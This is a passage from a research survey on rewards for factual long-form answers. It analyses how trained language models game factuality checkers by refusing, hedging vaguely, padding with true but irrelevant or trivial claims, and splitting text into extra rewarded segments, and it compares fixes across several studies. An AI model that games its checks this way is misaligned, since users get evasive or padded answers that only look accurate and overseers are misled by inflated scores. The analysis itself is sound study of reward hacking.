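Defenders of these rewards can argue that a model should write less when it knows less. Lin and colleagues asked two models for biographies of Marianne McAndrew, whom they describe as a rarely mentioned person, and the better-known Ji Sung. For McAndrew, the model trained only to follow instructions wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the model trained with their full method kept its answer relatively short. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung. We would want a model to adjust its level of detail this way,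 though two biographies are only an illustration.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) compares checklist rewards for open-ended medical questions. Deducting credit for incorrect content, instead of only giving credit for content that matches the checklist, raised the average medical score from 49.26 to 51.51. The full method, which includes this deduction, scored well and gave the shortest answers of any variant compared.

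The reply works well for the biographies in the 2025 experiment, where 70% to 80% of the untrained models' claims were unsupported. It works less well for LongFact, where Qwen3-4B already got nine in ten claims right. It also can't justify the missing key points on FACTS Grounding, because the supplied document contained the information.

For answers from memory, we would need to know both what the question called for and what the model knew. The methods above could be combined to measure this:

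1. Write a checklist of required points for each question, as in *From Refuse to Richness*.
2. Find the required points that are missing from the trained model's answer.
3. Turn each missing point into a direct question, ask the starting model many times, and count how often its answer is correct.

The third step resembles Tian and colleagues' confidence measure, but it checks the answers against a reference, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Leaving out a point is hard to justify if the starting model nearly always gets it right. If the model is usually wrong, omitting the point is better than guessing, and telling the reader that something is missing is better still. None of these studies reports this measurement.

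The cut-off between the two depends on how harmful errors are. If a false claim is three times as bad as a true one is good, the cut-off is 75%, as calculated earlier. The required points that an all-or-nothing reward discourages but the reader would want are then those the model would get right between 75% and 100% of the time.

Asking the trained model the same questions would show whether it had lost the facts or was only leaving them out. If training had also taught it to refuse, though, a refusal wouldn't show which had happened.

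## Refusals, hedges and short fragments

A policy can avoid losing reward without leaving anything out, by writing sentences that the judge doesn't check or that are hard to mark as wrong. Counting claims only partly reveals this, because a vague claim counts as much as an exact one.

### Sentences that need no evidence

In the all-or-nothing training, Wang and colleagues had the judge give each sentence one of four labels. A sentence is supported if the reference text entails it, contradictory if the text shows it to be false, and unsupported if the text does neither. The fourth label is for sentences that need no factual support, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. An answer passes if every sentence is supported or needs no support.

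The four labels match those in the judging prompts of *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the FACTS Grounding benchmark. Both prompts use the same example, in which "Enjoy your fruit!" is exempt. Without this exemption, every polite answer would fail, because no document can confirm a greeting.

Sentences that are exempt from fact-checking are the safest ones for a language model to write. Suppose the model is 90% sure of a sentence about Florey and Chain. Including it multiplies the chance of an answer with no factual errors by 0.9, whereas adding "The history of penicillin is a fascinating story" leaves that chance unchanged. A checker like VeriScore skips the second sentence, so it doesn't affect precision. The factuality model of Wu and colleagues predicts only "error" or "no error", so the sentence would probably earn +1 before weighting,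 as much as a true statement. Even if the relevance model recognised it as irrelevant, at the usual weights it would earn 0.5 for factuality and lose 0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2.

It isn't always clear whether a sentence is exempt. "Many historians see the Oxford work as the turning point" could pass as an opinion, though it is also a claim about historians. This gives the policy an incentive to phrase facts as opinions. Comparing the share of exempt sentences before and after training would show whether this happens, but Wang and colleagues don't report those shares.

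### Refusals that count as correct answers

An answer made up entirely of exempt sentences, such as a refusal, passes automatically. Under the published formula, a cleanly formatted refusal loses at most 0.2 for thin content, so its reward is at least 0.8. A detailed answer gets a reward of 1 if all its claims pass and 0 otherwise, so attempting one raises the expected reward only if the chance that every claim passes is above 80%. In the earlier example with 14 claims, that chance was 49%. The judge also records whether the answer completed the user's request, but the formula doesn't include this verdict. If the training code used it anyway, refusals would have received lower rewards.

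The incentive is almost the reverse for the short questions in the same training. A refusal scores 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a right answer 1, so guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%.

The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and the trained MiMo models refused about 20%. Wang and colleagues, who checked the answers by hand, think the models learned this caution from the short questions and carried it over to long answers. The reward for long answers may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

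Refusals can also depend heavily on the prompt. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed the model in only half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left this instruction out of every test prompt, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

The FActScore evaluation counts a refusal with no claims as a correct answer, so refusals raise the share of answers counted as entirely correct. MiMo's share rose from 1.0% to 21.2%. If 20 of every 100 answers were refusals, only about one of the other 80 was entirely correct, and the biographies it did write hardly improved. Qwen3-4B's share rose from 5.0% to 44.0%. Taking out 30 refusals per 100 answers leaves about 14 correct answers out of 70, or 20%, which is still a real improvement.

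These estimates are rough. The MiMo version trained with summarised reasoning scored 10.0%, below the reported refusal rate, so either it refused less often or some of its refusals contained claims that failed.

Many of these refusals probably helped the reader, since only about a fifth of MiMo's claims in biographies had been supported before training. The problem is that the score doesn't separate refusals from correct biographies. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report the two separately for short factual questions that models must answer from memory:

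| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 11.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

They point out that guessing is the best strategy for the first measure, while the last one encourages models to decline. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 on the last measure, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. GPT-5.1 is well ahead on the harmonic mean of the two accuracy measures, with 45.8 to GPT-5 mini's 24.2. These figures don't show which rewards led to the refusals. OpenAI has also released newer models since then.

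### A date, a period and a "may have"

A policy can also give answers that are hard to get wrong. The judge gives +1 to any sentence that the evidence doesn't contradict and −1 otherwise. Here are three versions of a sentence about penicillin, with invented chances of earning +1.

| Version | Chance of passing | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Oxford group tested penicillin on infected mice in 1940. | 70% | +0.40 |
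| The Oxford group tested penicillin on infected mice in the early 1940s. | 95% | +0.90 |
| The Oxford group may have tested penicillin on animals during the war. | 99% | +0.98 |

The least informative version gets the highest reward. Using a judge that requires supporting text wouldn't change the order, because any passage that supports the exact year also supports the other two versions. A weaker statement that follows from a stronger one is at least as likely to be true, so if a judge gives them equal credit, the weaker one is always at least as safe.

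One remedy is to give more credit for specific statements. Suppose a correct year scores 1, a correct period 0.5 and a correct "may have" 0, while any false sentence still scores −1. The expected rewards become 0.40 for the year, 0.425 for the period and −0.01 for the hedge. Hedging is no longer rewarded, and the year becomes the best choice once its chance of being correct exceeds about 71%. But the judge now has to rate both the truth and the specificity of each sentence, and the policy could exploit this by adding unnecessary precise details.

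Another remedy is to have the policy state its confidence and score that number. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score for stating the true probability. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, a claim stated with confidence $q$ earns $\log q$ if it is true and $\log(1-q)$ if it is false. If the policy has a 70% chance of being right about the year, its expected score is −0.61 when it states 70%, −0.69 when it states 50% and −1.39 when it states 99%.

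This score rewards honest confidence, but not informative claims. "The early 1940s", stated with 95% confidence, has an expected score of −0.20, better than the best possible score for the exact year. A policy that chooses which claims to make can still earn more by choosing vague ones.

### Scoring the answer by what a reader can predict

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in training by fixing the question in advance. They take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic. A simulated reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The policy's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer.

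Suppose the policy has to give the year of the mouse experiment, and only the years 1940 to 1943 are possible. If it writes "the early 1940s", the reader puts 25% on each year, for a score of −1.39. If it writes that 1940 has a 70% probability, the reader might put 70% on that year and 10% on each of the others. If the policy is right 70% of the time, the expected score is −0.94, so naming a specific year with a probability scores better than the vague answer, even though the year may be wrong.

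Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs in response to each request, and another language model summarised them. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries.
2. They trained it further with PPO, using the reader's score as the reward. Two smaller steps made up the simulated reader: one model extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and another gave each a probability.

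Compared with a model trained on the same data but rewarded only for giving the correct answer, the calibrated model was about as accurate or more accurate, and the confidence it conveyed matched its accuracy much more closely. Tests with human readers confirmed this on the trivia questions. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which weren't part of the training.

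The biographies show that vagueness can return when the model has no fixed question to answer. A language model split each biography into claims and converted hedges into probabilities, reading percentages directly and using a list of typical values for phrases. Band and colleagues were surprised that the model that had only been through the first stage was more accurate than the one rewarded for correct answers. They attribute this to the first-stage model's larger share of less precise claims, which still counted as correct.

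Their sample biographies of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer, fit this explanation. The model rewarded for correct answers gave his year of birth and dates for his career moves. The fully trained calibrated model gave no specific dates and expressed certainty only about his "profound impact" on Formula One cars. This is only one example, but it shows that an answer can openly express uncertainty and still contain little information.

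*LoGU* (2024) also trains models to express uncertainty in long answers, using fine-tuning followed by DPO. It reports higher factual accuracy and better-placed expressions of uncertainty on three datasets, with no loss of comprehensiveness. However, the datasets have no reference answers, so the study couldn't measure recall. It also treats uncertainty as binary, so it doesn't distinguish "probably" from "possibly".

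Hedging is desirable when it gives the reader information that a flat statement or a refusal would leave out. Band and colleagues describe a clinical report that names one diagnosis with 60% confidence and mentions two alternatives, which a doctor can use to decide on treatment. The hedge is reliable if diagnoses given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. A general warning that the report may contain errors would be much less useful, because it doesn't show which statements to doubt. A hedge is misleading if a supplied document settles the matter. Wang and colleagues suggest training models to match their tone to their confidence, but leave this to future work because it needs a reward that measures confidence reliably.

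### Disqualifying evasive answers

FACTS Grounding uses a simpler defence. Its 1,719 prompts each include a document, and an answer counts as accurate only if every claim in it is grounded in the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues added an eligibility check to stop models from scoring well by avoiding the question. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is ineligible because it gives no reasons, even though the document supports it.

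Three language models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each judge whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. If all three judge that it doesn't, the answer counts as inaccurate. Jacovi and colleagues report that this lowers scores by 1% to 5%. The overall averages in their tables fell by 0.4 points (for OpenAI's o1-preview) to 2.9 points (for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which dropped from first place to second).

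The check probably misses most evasive answers, so the small drop in scores doesn't show that they were rare. Jacovi and colleagues tested each judge on 450 answers, and the error rates imply that about 150 of these were ineligible. (The paper doesn't define the "positive" class in its table of error rates, but the small drop in scores makes sense only if "positive" means ineligible.) Claude missed 63% of the ineligible answers, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. All three have to agree that an answer is ineligible, so the combined check could have caught at most the 29 that GPT-4o caught. GPT-4o also flagged about 5% of the acceptable answers, so some of the drop in scores could come from false alarms.

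Jacovi and colleagues chose the strict agreement rule so that the check would remove only the worst answers and the benchmark would mainly measure grounding. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a policy trained against such a check could learn to write answers just specific enough to satisfy one of the three judges.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues use a more demanding rule in their benchmark of questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. A vague answer that avoids contradictions would usually fail on coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test on 67.7% of questions and avoided contradictions on 58.8%, while the figures for GPT-5 were 59.9% and 64.7%. Gemini passed both tests on 46.9% of questions and GPT-5 on 44.1%. The lists take human work, though, and the automated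 judge isn't fully reliable. Its coverage scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with those of human raters.

### Who decides where a segment ends

When each segment earns its own reward, the policy may also gain by changing the number of segments. Wu and colleagues split text at commas and semicolons, which the policy itself writes. An extra comma can therefore earn an extra relevance reward without adding content, as the reworded boiling-water sentence showed.

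In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead split the text where the next token is hard to predict. They use a copy of the model from before RL to predict each token, and start a new segment wherever the entropy of the prediction is above a threshold, usually 1.75. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible. After "Siddhartha", for example, "Gautama" is very likely, so the name would probably stay in one segment.

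This copy doesn't change during training, so the policy can't alter the rule, but it can still influence where the cuts fall because it generates the text. A comma no longer creates a segment automatically. However, the word after it may be hard to predict, so adding commas could still increase the number of segments.

Yin and colleagues also adjust the size of the rewards. From a set of example answers, they estimate the mean and standard deviation of segment rewards at each relative position $p$ in an answer. The adjusted reward is

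$$\frac{r-\mathrm{Mean}(p)}{\mathrm{Std}(p)}$$

so a segment that scores exactly the average for its position earns nothing. The training adds up these adjusted rewards, so splitting an answer into more average segments no longer raises the total.

In the fine-grained RLHF experiment, the starting policy's sentences passed as factual 73.5% of the time. This kind of adjustment would subtract the corresponding average reward from each sentence's reward. Adding a sentence would then raise the expected factuality reward only if its chance of passing was above 73.5%, instead of 50%. That would weaken the incentive to split sentences but strengthen the incentive to omit claims that are probably true.

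Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, using several ways of dividing text into segments. One version split the text at punctuation marks, including commas and semicolons, much as Wu and colleagues' relevance reward does. The table gives results on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

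| Unit that gets a reward | Average length in characters | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before this training) | 1,473 | 14.4% | 18.9% |
| Whole answer | 2,164 | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| Text between punctuation marks | 2,626 | 32.9% | 25.6% |
| Entropy-based segment | 2,257 | 34.5% | 31.1% |

Splitting answers into segments at punctuation produced the longest answers, 21% longer than with one reward per answer. It also raised the ordinary win rate but lowered the length-adjusted one, so the judge may have preferred these answers more for their length than their quality. The extra length is consistent with the policy writing more segments to collect more rewards, but each version also had its own reward model, which could have affected length too.

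Adjusting the reward by position made a large difference. Without any adjustment, the entropy-based version's answers averaged 2,446 characters, and its length-adjusted win rate was only 19.6%. Subtracting a single average for all positions barely changed the length (2,420), so removing the average reward doesn't reliably stop answers from growing. This may be because the policy improves during training, so its typical segment starts to score above the old average and each additional segment again earns a positive reward.

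Longer answers aren't necessarily more fragmented, though. The reward formula implies that policies would split sentences to collect more rewards, but these experiments haven't shown that they do, because neither Wu's team nor Yin's compared the number and length of segments before and after training.

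## True statements that do not answer the question

In an early experiment at Meta, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A useful answer would have mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation. The model's answer still had high precision and plenty of detail, because a fact-checker tests each claim against the evidence without considering whether it answers the question.

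The policies in the last two sections lowered their risk of error by leaving claims out, refusing or being vague. This model kept making exact claims, but about something other than what was asked.

### A reward with terms for detail and relevance

To prevent both omission and padding, Chen and colleagues gave each correctly formatted answer the reward

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y_{\text{ans}} \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

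where $F$ is again the number of supported claims out of $T$. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is the smoothed precision discussed earlier. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional claim add less than the one before. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds 0.065 to the reward, and going from 30 to 40 adds 0.028.

The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. The model from before the training writes its own answer ($y_{\text{ref}}$) and then judges which of the two answers is better. The new answer receives $\mu$ if it is judged better and nothing if it is not. This comparison measures overall quality, so an answer with some padding can still receive the full $\mu$.

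Chen and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.1, which enough padding can outweigh. Suppose 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, for a smoothed precision of 0.73. Adding 25 true but irrelevant statements raises the precision to 0.83, and that gain is worth as much as winning the comparison. When the reward also includes the detail term at $\lambda = 0.1$, 14 such statements are enough.

### What each term did

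Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. First, they had the model write ten answers with reasoning to each of 3,000 synthetic questions, and fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest precision for each question. Then they trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, such as how credit card interest is calculated, using four answers to each.

The evaluation used six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The original VeriScore checked the claims with its own fine-tuned models, whereas the faster version used in training relied on Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o compared each answer with the untrained model's answer, a comparison Llama-3.1-8B had made during training. Using different models for evaluation makes it less likely that the gains come from exploiting one judge.

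The table gives averages over the six sets. The claim counts are per answer, and the win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
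| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points and added 6.5 supported claims per answer, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers. Adding the detail term to the reward improved both precision and detail further, but the win rate against the untrained model fell to 36.9%. In these answers, Chen and colleagues found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

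The claim counts are consistent with the detail term adding easy claims when there is no relevance term. Compared with the precision-only run, the run with the detail term had 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the extra claims were therefore supported, far above the model's usual precision. With the relevance term, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones. Only 71% of those extra claims were supported, so they look more like the model's ordinary claims. The comparison is indirect because each result comes from a separately trained model.

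Adding the relevance term to a reward for precision alone raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, while lowering precision by only 1.6 points and detail by one claim. When the reward already included both precision and detail, at $\lambda = 0.01$, adding relevance raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8%. But with ten times as much weight on detail, the model produced 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, and its win rate fell to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a return of reward hacking.

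The evidence for the smaller detail weight is less convincing. At $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30.0 supported claims to 38.3 adds only 0.0024 to the reward, about the same as raising precision by a quarter of a percentage point. Such a small incentive seems unlikely to cause such a large change, and Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the difference between those two rows may be chance.

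The win rate is also an indirect measure of padding, because style or organisation can lower it too. Nobody counted the irrelevant claims in these answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, which they considered too expensive.

Even the version with the relevance term may pad its answers when it has learned little about a subject. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 and precision from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the win rate was only 47.1%. The model had no search engine, so it may have recalled more facts by reasoning first, or it may have switched to safer, more general statements.

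In one published example, the question was what the Bellevue Hospital Center is. The untrained model's answer included a riot and a fire that never happened, and a fictitious psychiatric career for the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The trained model's answer omitted all of this and added the hospital's correct address. But it gave both the address and the founding date twice, and included the statement that a major medical centre is equipped to handle emergencies.

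### Why the precision reward did not reduce detail

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers, and say they saw this in their own experiments. Their ablation seems to contradict the warning, since the precision-only run increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. They don't explain the discrepancy.

Supported claims per answer rose, but unsupported claims fell by more, so the total fell from 45.6 to 40.1. The policy could still have achieved high precision with far fewer claims.

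Smoothing may be one reason it didn't, but smoothing mainly penalizes very short answers. At 75% precision, doubling an answer from 40 claims to 80 raises the smoothed score by only 0.009.

The fine-tuning before GRPO probably matters more. It had already reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, so GRPO started from unusually sparse answers and had room to add detail. Supported claims probably fell because the researchers chose the most precise of ten answers without controlling for length. When Amatya and colleagues repeated this stage, supported claims also fell, from 12.0 to 10.3 in biographies and from 19.8 to 17.1 in answers to general factual requests.

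Padding could explain why the count rose above the untrained model's 23.5, which a low starting point doesn't explain. Adding a true general statement raises both precision and the number of supported claims, and padding would also explain the lower win rate. These explanations are inferences from the formula and the published averages. Repeating the training with plain precision, or without the first stage of fine-tuning, would help distinguish them.

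### Matching the length of preferred answers

Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO in place of GRPO. They sampled ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, which had to be more than 10 points. More precise answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO can train the model to write short answers rather than accurate ones. To prevent this, they used only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 10%.

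| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Length matching seems to have worked, since DPO raised the number of supported claims instead of reducing it, but the win rate fell by 13 points. When two answers are about equally long, the more precise one usually has more true statements, but the selection doesn't require them to be relevant. The model trained with DPO may therefore have learned to pad, although Chen and colleagues don't say whether its answers contained more irrelevant facts.

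The paper presents GRPO as the better method, partly because its win rate is 16.6 points higher than DPO's. Most of that gap probably comes from the relevance term, which the DPO pairs lacked. GRPO rewarded for precision alone is the fairer comparison, and it beats DPO by only 5.7 points.

### Biographies of people the model doesn't know

Amatya and colleagues give several examples from their training run without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it had no information about him. It added that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. This answer had a smoothed precision of 0.93. The model answered a request about Rangi Te Kanawa with facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67, and a request about Alexandre Hohagen with the origins of his first name and surname, which scored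 0.75.

This part of the reward scores honest refusals too low. A plain refusal contains no claims, so its smoothed precision is 0/1 = 0, but adding 13 supported generalities raises it to 13/14 = 0.93. An ordinary biography from the untrained model, with about 12 of its 28 claims supported, would score about 0.41, or 0.51 if it won the relevance comparison, still far below the padded refusal. The all-or-nothing reward in the previous section scored plain refusals too high, since they could earn at least 0.8.

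Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler". They found it in 36% of the biographies from their later run, which included the relevance term, and the reward rose with the amount of filler. This supports the point about the incentive, but it doesn't show that the training caused the padding. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives the average amount of filler per answer:

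| Test | Untrained model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| General factual requests | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Filler fell slightly in the biographies and rose slightly in the other answers. Like the first run, this one was short, so the incentive may not have had time to take effect. The counts are also uncertain because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant. Among the claims it marked irrelevant on which two human annotators agreed with each other, the annotators confirmed only 55%.

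### Trivial and repeated claims

Padding can also be on topic but carry almost no information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden consisting of "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect factual precision. Their filter, also called Core, removes trivial and repeated claims before the fact-checker calculates precision.

The filter starts with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject in the domain. For biographies, these include that the subject is a person, exists and breathes. Another model then estimates how likely each claim in the answer is, given each of these statements. The weight of claim $c$ is

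$$w(c) = \min_{h}\big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the list. A claim that one of the statements makes 90% likely has a weight of at most 0.11, while a claim that none of them makes more than 1% likely has a weight of at least 4.6. The filter drops claims that follow directly from a statement on the list.

From the remaining claims, the filter selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. If an answer yields both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", only one can count, and the second normally has the higher weight. The filter also requires a fixed share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because claim extraction can introduce errors.

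To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much weaker GPT-2 to write bad answers, fine-tuning them on texts full of obvious facts and, separately, on texts that repeated easy facts. They checked the biographies with FActScore and the medical answers with SAFE, which uses web search. The table shows precision with and without the filter.

| Model and style | Biographies | Biographies with Core | Medical answers | Medical answers with Core |
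| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ordinary answers | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's obvious facts scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. The filter cut the score for the obvious facts to almost nothing. It lowered the score for the ordinary biographies by only about 4 points but for ordinary medical answers by 12, so its effect on normal text varies by subject.

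Jiang and colleagues also took ordinary biographies, made about half of their supported facts false, and added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the originals. With the filter on, they never scored higher than the originals.

These experiments show that trivial claims can inflate precision. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such claims, because the researchers trained the models to make them. Jiang and colleagues also tested the filter only as a way to measure answers, not as part of a reward. They note that the filter depends on the models that judge entailment and likelihood, and that it may not prevent every way of inflating the score.

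The basic filter would not have caught the answer about Leon Wildes either. Specific facts about immigration law don't follow from "Leon Wildes is a person", so they would count as informative. Jiang and colleagues describe an extension that sets a claim's weight to zero if a language model judges its sentence irrelevant.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give some evidence that a policy can learn to write empty sentences during training. They call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of its sentences supported by the supplied passages, and penalized copying from those passages. Copying fell from 38.8% to 11.8% of the text, but vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4% and refusals from 6.1% to 64.5%.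 The penalty made copying a less rewarding way to produce supported sentences, and the policy shifted to other easy ways of producing them.

Pham and colleagues then designed a reward that gives no credit to vacuous sentences. Policies trained with it didn't write noticeably more of them in any of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The test is simpler than Core because it doesn't need a list of obvious statements for each domain, but like Core, it would accept a specific but off-topic fact if the passages supported it.

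### Long lists of emotion words

A similar problem appeared in a different task. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person showed in a video, with no fixed set of labels. The reward was the F1 score of the model's list against one written by human annotators.

The scoring merged synonyms before comparing the model's words with the annotators' list, so "happy" and "joyful" counted as one emotion. Adding a synonym therefore did not lower the score, and adding a word with a different meaning might produce another match. The model began to write long lists with many redundant words.

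Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by one of three penalties when the model's list was longer than the annotators'. With $n$ words in the model's list and $m$ in the annotators', the factors were:

| Penalty factor | Value for 6 words against 3 | Score on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| $\log m / \log n$ | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.25 | 67.60 |

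All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than one point, so most of the extra words had added very little to it. The strictest penalty caused problems with the reward during training, and Lian and colleagues recommend the other two, which scored almost the same in repeated runs.

These penalties work because the annotators' list shows roughly how many emotions to name. For an open question about penicillin or Leon Wildes, there is no similar guide to how many claims to make, and a limit that suits one question would remove useful detail from the answer to another.

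## Ways of balancing the rewards

An open question doesn't show how many claims its answer should contain, so researchers have tried counting claims, setting a target number, writing checklists and rating how useful each claim is. These methods can restore detail that a factuality reward removes, but some also bring back false claims, padding or refusals.

### Rewarding the number of claims

Wang and colleagues noticed that their all-or-nothing reward led to brief, uninformative answers, and tested two other ways of discouraging such answers. One divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the untrained model's answer, with the score capped at 1. The other gave a reward of 1 if a language model judged the new answer more informative than the untrained model's.

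The ratio made answers longer late in training, but it also gave the lowest accuracy of the options on all three long-answer tests. It counts every claim, including false ones, and the all-or-nothing reward does little to offset this on hard questions. Suppose the ratio has a weight of 0.2 and the untrained model makes 20 claims, so each additional claim adds 0.01 to the reward. Before training, only 1% of MiMo's biographies were entirely correct, so adding a claim that is certain to be false lowers the expected all-or-nothing reward by only 0.01, and the policy loses nothing overall. On FACTS Grounding, where 35% of MiMo's answers were entirely correct, an additional claim would need about a 97% chance of being right to break even.

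Comparing answers for informativeness didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model's long answers contained so many false claims that the judge consistently preferred the shorter, more accurate ones. But the judge was supposed to ignore accuracy, so this explanation works only if it disregarded its instructions. If it did, the reward would also give the policy no signal to add detail when nearly all the answers in a GRPO group win, because they earn the same reward.

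Chen and colleagues at Meta used a similar comparison for overall quality, and it raised their model's win rate. Comparing against the untrained model can therefore be useful, but it doesn't reliably preserve detail.

### A target number of supported claims

Counting only supported claims removes the direct reward for false ones. F1@K, a measure from the paper that introduced LongFact, does this with a fixed target $K$ chosen by the researcher. Like VeriScore's F1, it combines precision with recall capped at $K$ supported claims, but VeriScore sets $K$ to the median across several models' answers.

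With $K = 20$, an answer with 5 supported claims out of 5 has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 24 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, so it scores 0.82, although precision alone would rank it below the first answer.

Until an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$ reaches the target, its score is $2S/(T+K)$. Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported then raises the expected score when

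$$p > \frac{S}{T+K}$$

which is half the current score. The threshold is 0.20 for the first answer and 0.41 for the second. It never reaches 0.5 before the target, so as a reward F1@K would encourage some claims that are more likely false than true. Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, the threshold jumps to roughly its precision. With 20 supported claims out of 26, for example, it is 0.77. The choice of $K$ therefore determines where the policy stops guessing and becomes cautious.

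No value of $K$ suits every question. Researchers have used both 64 and 100 for the same test, LongFact. An answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.95 if $K$ is 32, 0.79 if it is 64 and 0.60 if it is 100.

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained models with F1@100 using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need them in pairs. They labelled an answer good if its F1@100 exceeded 0.75, and a sentence good only if all its claims were supported. After each round of training, the model wrote new answers for the next round.

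Even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 claims to be labelled good, so a short, accurate account of how penicillin became a medicine would be labelled bad. An answer with 80% precision needs about 71 supported claims. The paper prints the recall formula with all claims in the numerator, but its reported scores match the usual version, which counts only supported claims.

The LongFact results below are averages per answer. Multiplying the number of claims by precision gives approximate counts of supported and unsupported claims.

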